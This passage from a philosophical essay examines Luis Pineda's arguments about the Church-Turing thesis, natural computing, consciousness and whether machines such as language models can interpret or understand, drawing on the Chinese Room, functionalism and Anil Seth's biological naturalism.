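The best reply is that Pineda words the thesis more broadly. In 2024 he writes that it also makes the Turing machine the most general computing engine that anyone can ever conceive, and that every other sufficiently general device computes exactly the same functions. An ordinary computer connected to a device for *h* would be a general device that computes more, so on this wording he is right that it would refute the thesis. (The part about what anyone can conceive is false already. In 1939 Turing described a machine with an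 "oracle" that answers questions no ordinary Turing machine can.)

But both of Pineda's papers also give the narrow form, and the evidence for it doesn't establish the broad one. The agreement between different formalisms is good evidence about what can be computed by following rules, but much weaker evidence about what physics allows.

It would also be hard to know that a device computed *h*. Any finite set of correct answers forms a finite function, and as Pineda showed, a table can compute any finite function. No finite series of tests could therefore distinguish the device from a Turing machine with a large enough table. Some answers would be hard to check, because running a machine can confirm that it halts but never that it doesn't. One wrong answer would be enough to reject the device, but to accept it, people would need a well-supported physical theory that explained why it worked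 for every input.

Known physics offers no obvious candidate. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, note that physicists have proved undecidability in mathematical models of physical systems, but that every such case relies on some kind of infinity, such as unlimited precision. For example, if a rod's length in metres, written in binary, were 0 point *h*(1), *h*(2), *h*(3) and so on, anyone who could measure it exactly could read off the whole halting function. But after about 33 binary digits, the precision of the measurement reaches the size of an atom, and a rod has no well-defined length much below that scale.

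### Two arguments about cognition

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands of the University of Sussex, who do not cite Pineda, argue that cognitive science has tacitly treated the limits of Turing machines as limits on the mind. They conjecture that living things may exploit some non-computable physical phenomenon. Their main case is agency, the capacity to decide what to do. If every cognitive process is computable, they argue, each state of the system fixes the next, so an agent has no opportunity to make a decision and our experience of agency is false. They suggest that a small non-computable influence might make decisions possible, though a large one would destroy the order that living things depend on. They don't claim that brains solve the halting problem, which they consider even less plausible than the idea that organisms are weaker than Turing machines.

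This argument seems to confuse computability with determinism. The halting function is not computable, but it has one fixed value for every argument, so a brain that computed it would be no freer to make decisions than one that did addition. Chance leaves the outcome open but gives nobody control over it. Pineda similarly connects the two ideas when he calls the strong versions of the Church-Turing thesis "a reissue of Laplace's determinism". But computability and determinism are independent, because a universe could obey strict laws that no Turing machine can calculate, or laws of chance whose probabilities a Turing machine can easily calculate.

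Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands' most concrete evidence comes from robot controllers that Husbands and other colleagues evolved directly on a chip. An evolutionary search set the transistors' dimensions and connections. The resulting circuits could steer a robot by sight, but they worked much worse on another chip, or even on another part of the same chip. Simplified circuits and algorithmic equivalents failed to reproduce the behaviour, evidently because they left out physical details that the originals relied on. That isn't evidence that a more detailed simulation would also fail, and the two researchers say only that it is difficult to imagine how anyone could show the dynamics to be computable.

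They also count as non-computable any process whose random output has no description shorter than itself. This is right for an infinite output, but a finite one, like a patternless table, can always be produced by a program that contains it. No organism lives long enough to produce an infinite output.

Petters and Jung, who do not cite Pineda either, say that the computational mind lies beyond the scope of the Church-Turing thesis. This sounds like a claim that minds compute more functions, but they explicitly reject that. By its scope they mean processes that take one finite input, run undisturbed and return one output. They list seven ways to depart from this pattern: interaction with the outside world, several processes at once, operation that never ends, real-time clocks, richer input such as sensor data, true randomness, and programs that examine themselves. In their view each can make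 a system more expressive, in the sense that it can represent more kinds of process, but none adds a computable function. (Others have claimed that real-number input does, and they do not follow them.)

In one of their examples, a Lisp program can detect whether someone called a function with 7 or with 3 + 4, whereas a Java method receives 7 either way. Both languages can compute the same functions on numbers.

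Some of these additions fall within the thesis's scope if described differently. A device that stores earlier questions in effect maps the whole history of questions to its next answer, and if that mapping has an algorithm, a Turing machine with the history on its tape can compute it. Timing is different because a Turing machine's steps have no set duration, so it would need clock readings in its input to recognise a double click.

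Petters and Jung also give better support than Pineda does for the idea that some forms of computing resist comparison. They write that computer scientists have several powerful formalisms for networks of communicating processes but so far no way to rank them by computational power. But the lack of an agreed measure doesn't make comparison a category mistake, since someone may yet find one. There is already a measure for functions, and by their account a system with all seven additions is exactly as powerful as a Turing machine on that measure.

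## Natural computing, consciousness and the limits of artificial intelligence

Pineda's argument about minds does not require brains to compute more than Turing machines do, although he leaves that possibility open. It depends on who does the interpreting. By natural computing Pineda means the computing that the brains of humans and some other animals do, if they do any. His argument has five steps:

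1. Nothing computes unless someone interprets the representations involved.
2. Artificial machines transform representations but don't interpret them, so people have to.
3. A brain has no outside user. If it computes, the same agent must both transform the representations and interpret them.
4. Interpreting is a conscious or felt act. Whoever discovered the brain's mode of computing would therefore also solve the "hard problem" of consciousness, the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the question of why any physical process comes with experience.
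5. If brains have no such mode, they do not compute, and the mind is something else.

The conclusion is conditional. Pineda does not say whether the mind is computational, and he sees no plausible answer in sight.

Other writers use "natural computing" much more broadly than Pineda does. In *Alan Turing's Legacy* (2012), the philosopher and computer scientist Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic includes techniques inspired by nature, computer simulations of natural phenomena, and computing with materials such as DNA. Most of that work has nothing to do with consciousness, so its successes are not evidence that natural computing in Pineda's sense exists.

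Step 4 is open to question. Suppose neuroscientists worked out the code in which a brain stores faces, and every operation it performs on that code. They would have found a mode by Pineda's definition, but they could still ask why seeing a face feels like anything. In 2024 Pineda also required an account of how the brain interprets its representations and why this involves experience. With that addition step 4 is true, but only because finding the mode now includes solving the hard problem. In 2025 he wrote more cautiously that the mode's properties "may be causal" to experience.

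Pineda is less cautious when he writes in 2024 that computing explains nothing in the study of cognition until someone characterises the brain's mode, and that scientists could drop the idea as they dropped the ether. In 2020 he had called mental algorithms a very productive metaphor that people should not take literally, which seems closer to the truth. In the 1990s, for example, neuroscientists noticed that some dopamine neurons fire much like the error signal in a learning algorithm computer scientists had already devised. This helps to explain how animals learn from rewards, whether or not it helps to explain consciousness. The algorithm can do this even if, as Pineda could argue, it is only a model, like a simulated storm.

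### Clues to the brain's mode

Pineda's suggestions about how the brain works are tentative. People are bad at long calculations without paper, which counts against the idea that the brain mainly runs algorithms. Perception supplies particular cases more often than general rules, and people constantly reason backwards, for instance from symptoms to a disease. In 2024 he infers that the brain probably stores information in an overlapping, associative and somewhat indeterminate form and processes it in parallel, perhaps also using some simple algorithms. Parts of the brain may not compute at all but only control things, as a thermostat does.

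Pineda suggests that working memory and episodic memory might hold inner representations. But in 2025 he added that nobody knows what form these representations take, or whether they are marks on a medium at all.

Psychologists have found that people solve probability problems more easily when the information is given as counts of cases, or "natural frequencies", than as percentages. Pineda argued in 2020 that a Turing machine would have to translate the counts into strings of symbols, so the problem would be just as hard for it either way. He concluded that counts are closer to the brain's own mode of computing.

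People's preference for counts over probabilities is weak evidence of which mode of computing they use, because a Turing machine would also need fewer steps with counts. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. The chance that someone with a positive result is ill is (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 7.5%. In counts, 8 of the 10 ill people in every 1,000 test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so the chance is 8 / (8 + 99). This gives the same answer in fewer steps because whoever supplied the counts has already done the multiplications.

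### Whether machines interpret

No published reply to Pineda by name has come to light, nor has a review of his 2021 book, so the objections to his second step come from the general debate about computing and minds. (The 2024 paper did get close attention before publication. It was with the journal for more than two years, and Pineda thanks the reviewers for "deep and productive feedback".)

Pineda supports the step mainly with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to assemble answers that read like a native speaker's, without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the man does everything a computer would do. In Pineda's terms, the man works at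 the symbol level and has no knowledge level for Chinese.

The best-known objection is the systems reply. It holds that the man is only one part of the room, somewhat like a processor in a computer, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and that he would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. A defender of the reply can say that the man would then contain two systems, and that the one that speaks English has no access to what the other understands. That sounds odd, but a man who had memorised enough rules to converse in Chinese would be very unusual, and it isn't clear how far we should trust our intuitions about him.

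Pineda adds that a Turing machine lacks "the functional and structural ingredients" to interpret anything. He doesn't say what these ingredients are, and by his own account he couldn't, because nobody knows what lets a brain interpret. As a claim about all machines, this seems to me the weakest point in the argument. Not knowing the ingredients is a reason to leave open whether computers can interpret, but the second step of the argument rules this out.

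Pineda could reply that people know from their own case that brains produce experience, while engineers can explain everything a computer does without mentioning experience. But chemists could also fully describe the chemistry of neurons without mentioning experience.

A related problem is who interprets the brain's own representations. In 2025 Pineda raised it against the philosopher Jerry Fodor's proposal that people think in an inner code, the language of thought. Pineda argued that if a computational process outside the Turing machine reads this code, then something that isn't a Turing machine computes. That doesn't follow, because one Turing machine can read another's tape. Pineda's own account faces the problem too, because an inner interpreter that used further representations would need another interpreter, and so on without end. One option he considered in 2024 is that the brain's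 operations on its representations are themselves the interpretations. This stops the regress, but he would then need to explain why physical operations in a brain can interpret without an outside reader while those in a computer can't.

Some writers say that criticism of this kind applies only to an abstract model of computing. In *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems* (2009), Dodig-Crnkovic argues that the classic objections to computational theories of mind concern the Turing machine model and do not apply to embodied, physical computing. *The Architecture of Mind as a Network of Networks* quotes a similar warning that doubts about the classical model do not automatically apply to real computing systems. Pineda answers that a body and an environment do not by themselves give a machine's states meaning. He is right that more argument is needed, but his claim that they never could do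 so also needs more argument.

### Entropy and the value of decisions

Searle's second answer to the systems reply was that if turning inputs into outputs were enough for a mind, stomachs, thermostats and adding machines would have minds too. Pineda uses a conjecture he calls the "potential productivity of decisions" to try to explain why they don't.

He pictures a graph with an agent's entropy, or indeterminacy, on the horizontal axis and the overall value of its decisions on the vertical axis. The curve is roughly a bell:

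| Entropy | Value of decisions | Pineda's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | None | Tools, programmed robots, Turing machines |
| Low | Small | Workers in a highly automated factory, addictive behaviour |
| Moderate | Highest | Conversation, cooperation, creativity, free will |
| Very high | Small again | People caught in an earthquake or a pandemic |

Pineda puts the entropy of organs close to zero and that of artefacts at exactly zero, so in his view they have little or no agency and cannot have minds. He suggests measuring entropy by the average length of the messages an agent sends, or by the energy it uses to communicate. Neither is a good measure of how much freedom an agent has to decide, since a chess champion who plays in silence would score close to zero while making excellent decisions.

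A language model is a harder test than a thermostat. It is a neural network that writes text in steps, at each one assigning a probability to every possible next word and usually drawing a word at random according to these probabilities. If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy of that step is 1.75 bits. Users can often change the entropy through a setting. At the lowest setting, the model always picks the most likely word, so the entropy is zero. For open-ended writing, very low settings tend to produce repetitive text and very high ones gibberish. The best results come in between, which gives a bell curve much like Pineda's, but hardly anyone would say that raising the setting gives the model a mind.

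Pineda could reply that the model's entropy is still zero, because computers usually draw pseudo-random numbers, which a formula fixes in advance, and because he treats any random input as a hidden argument anyway. But one could also treat noise in a brain as a hidden argument, and in 2025 he assigns an entropy above zero to the probabilistic Turing machine, which a word-sampling model closely resembles.

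He could also say that the model's words are not messages. According to the 2024 paper, machines exchange signals but do not communicate, because they have no interpretations to express. By that rule, no machine could score above zero, however it behaved. But the rule assumes that machines have no minds, so their position on the graph can't be evidence that they have none.

Pineda's best reply, which he gives in 2025, is that indeterminacy may be necessary for a mind but is not sufficient. This deals with the language model and with a lump of uranium, whose atoms decay at random. Experience then separates people from both, but Pineda says it is still unexplained. Searle and his critics disagree about whether the right kind of system would understand and experience anything, so the curve doesn't help settle their dispute. It also doesn't answer the systems reply, whose defenders claim only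 that a system able to converse in Chinese understands Chinese, and needn't say that a stomach understands anything.

### Functionalism and biological naturalism

Functionalists reject the second step because they define a mental state by its causal role. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing, distress and avoidance. On this view, a machine whose states had all the right roles would have a mind, whatever its parts were made of.

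In a common argument that a machine could understand and have experiences, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal in the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, including what they say about their experiences. If understanding disappears along the way, it is hard to say when, or why the person never notices. Pineda could answer that experience depends on the brain's physical mode, which the chips may not share. His position is consistent, but it means someone could sincerely describe a sunset while experiencing nothing.

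Pineda says that functionalists wrongly equate artificial and natural computing. But they can accept that brains and computers work very differently and claim only that the difference doesn't matter to the mind. He would have to refute that claim.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, a view closer to Pineda's that takes its name from Searle. Seth thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it. A neuron's signalling is hard to separate from its metabolism, whereas a computer's program can be separated from its hardware. He also argues that conscious experience is based on the brain's predictions about the body, which help keep an organism alive.

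Seth therefore proposes a candidate for the ingredient that Pineda leaves unspecified. Nobody has shown that metabolism matters to experience, so the candidate may be wrong, but researchers can investigate it. In Pineda's terms, Seth's view implies that living processes could be the mode of natural computing if they transform representations, and that the mind is not computational if they don't.

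### What follows for artificial intelligence

Pineda counts neural networks on digital computers as Turing machines, so his second step implies that a language model understands no more than a payroll program does. He sides with what he calls weak AI, the view that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them, against strong AI, the view that they can understand. In 2024 he also noted that, on the weak view, a robot could behave exactly like a person and still experience nothing, so his thesis doesn't limit what machines can do.

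Some of his other remarks are about how well AI systems perform, and these are much less convincing now than when he made them. In the 2024 paper he writes that the "mental competence" of the most sophisticated programs and robots is very limited compared with that of humans and many animals. In an article for Nuevos Diálogos' 2023 magazine issue on AI, *De la ciencia ficción al apocalipsis… ¿y la realidad?*, he and the UNAM philosopher Raymundo Morado accepted that computers already exceeded people at many things, but said that neural networks could not manipulate symbols and were very limited at modelling thought.

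In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's language model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Claude is a neural network, and writing such a proof consists entirely of manipulating symbols.

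Pineda can still say that Claude understood none of it, and his quotation marks around "mental competence" may mean that he meant understanding rather than results. But he offers the remark as a sign that the Turing machine may be a poor basis for explaining minds, and that sign gets weaker as machines do more.

He made a similar argument in a public talk in August 2023. According to Rueda (2023), in *La AMC y el C3 inauguran CITA con un panel interdisciplinario*, he said that ChatGPT states falsehoods, contradicts itself and makes errors of judgement, and that being stubborn and contradictory is a sign of not thinking. But people do all of these things while thinking. He and Morado make the same point in their article, where they write that much of the intelligence researchers want to reproduce is fallible. The argument also fits badly with his theory. If perfect behaviour would not show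 that a machine thinks, it is odd to treat mistakes as evidence that it doesn't. A better model could also make the argument obsolete without any change in whether machines have experience.

In the same talk, Pineda said the idea that machines will dominate the world is unfounded, though he expected them to replace some jobs and called for a better-educated and more critical public. His two main papers draw no conclusion about AI risk or regulation, and his thesis doesn't support one, because a system could do serious harm without experiencing anything, just as a chess program can beat someone without experiencing the game.

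The magazine article says that opinions differ on machine rights and presents Pineda's view as his alone. He holds that AI systems have no intentions and hence no free will, so they cannot make genuine decisions or have rights. In his view, the programmer makes a chess program's decisions, even without knowing what the moves will be. Yet he places the ethical responsibility on whoever uses a program in a particular situation, including a program that drives a car or fires a weapon. This makes users responsible for decisions that he attributes to the programmer. The claim that the programmer decides also fits a trained neural network poorly, because the network's behaviour depends largely on numbers that a training process set and no programmer chose.
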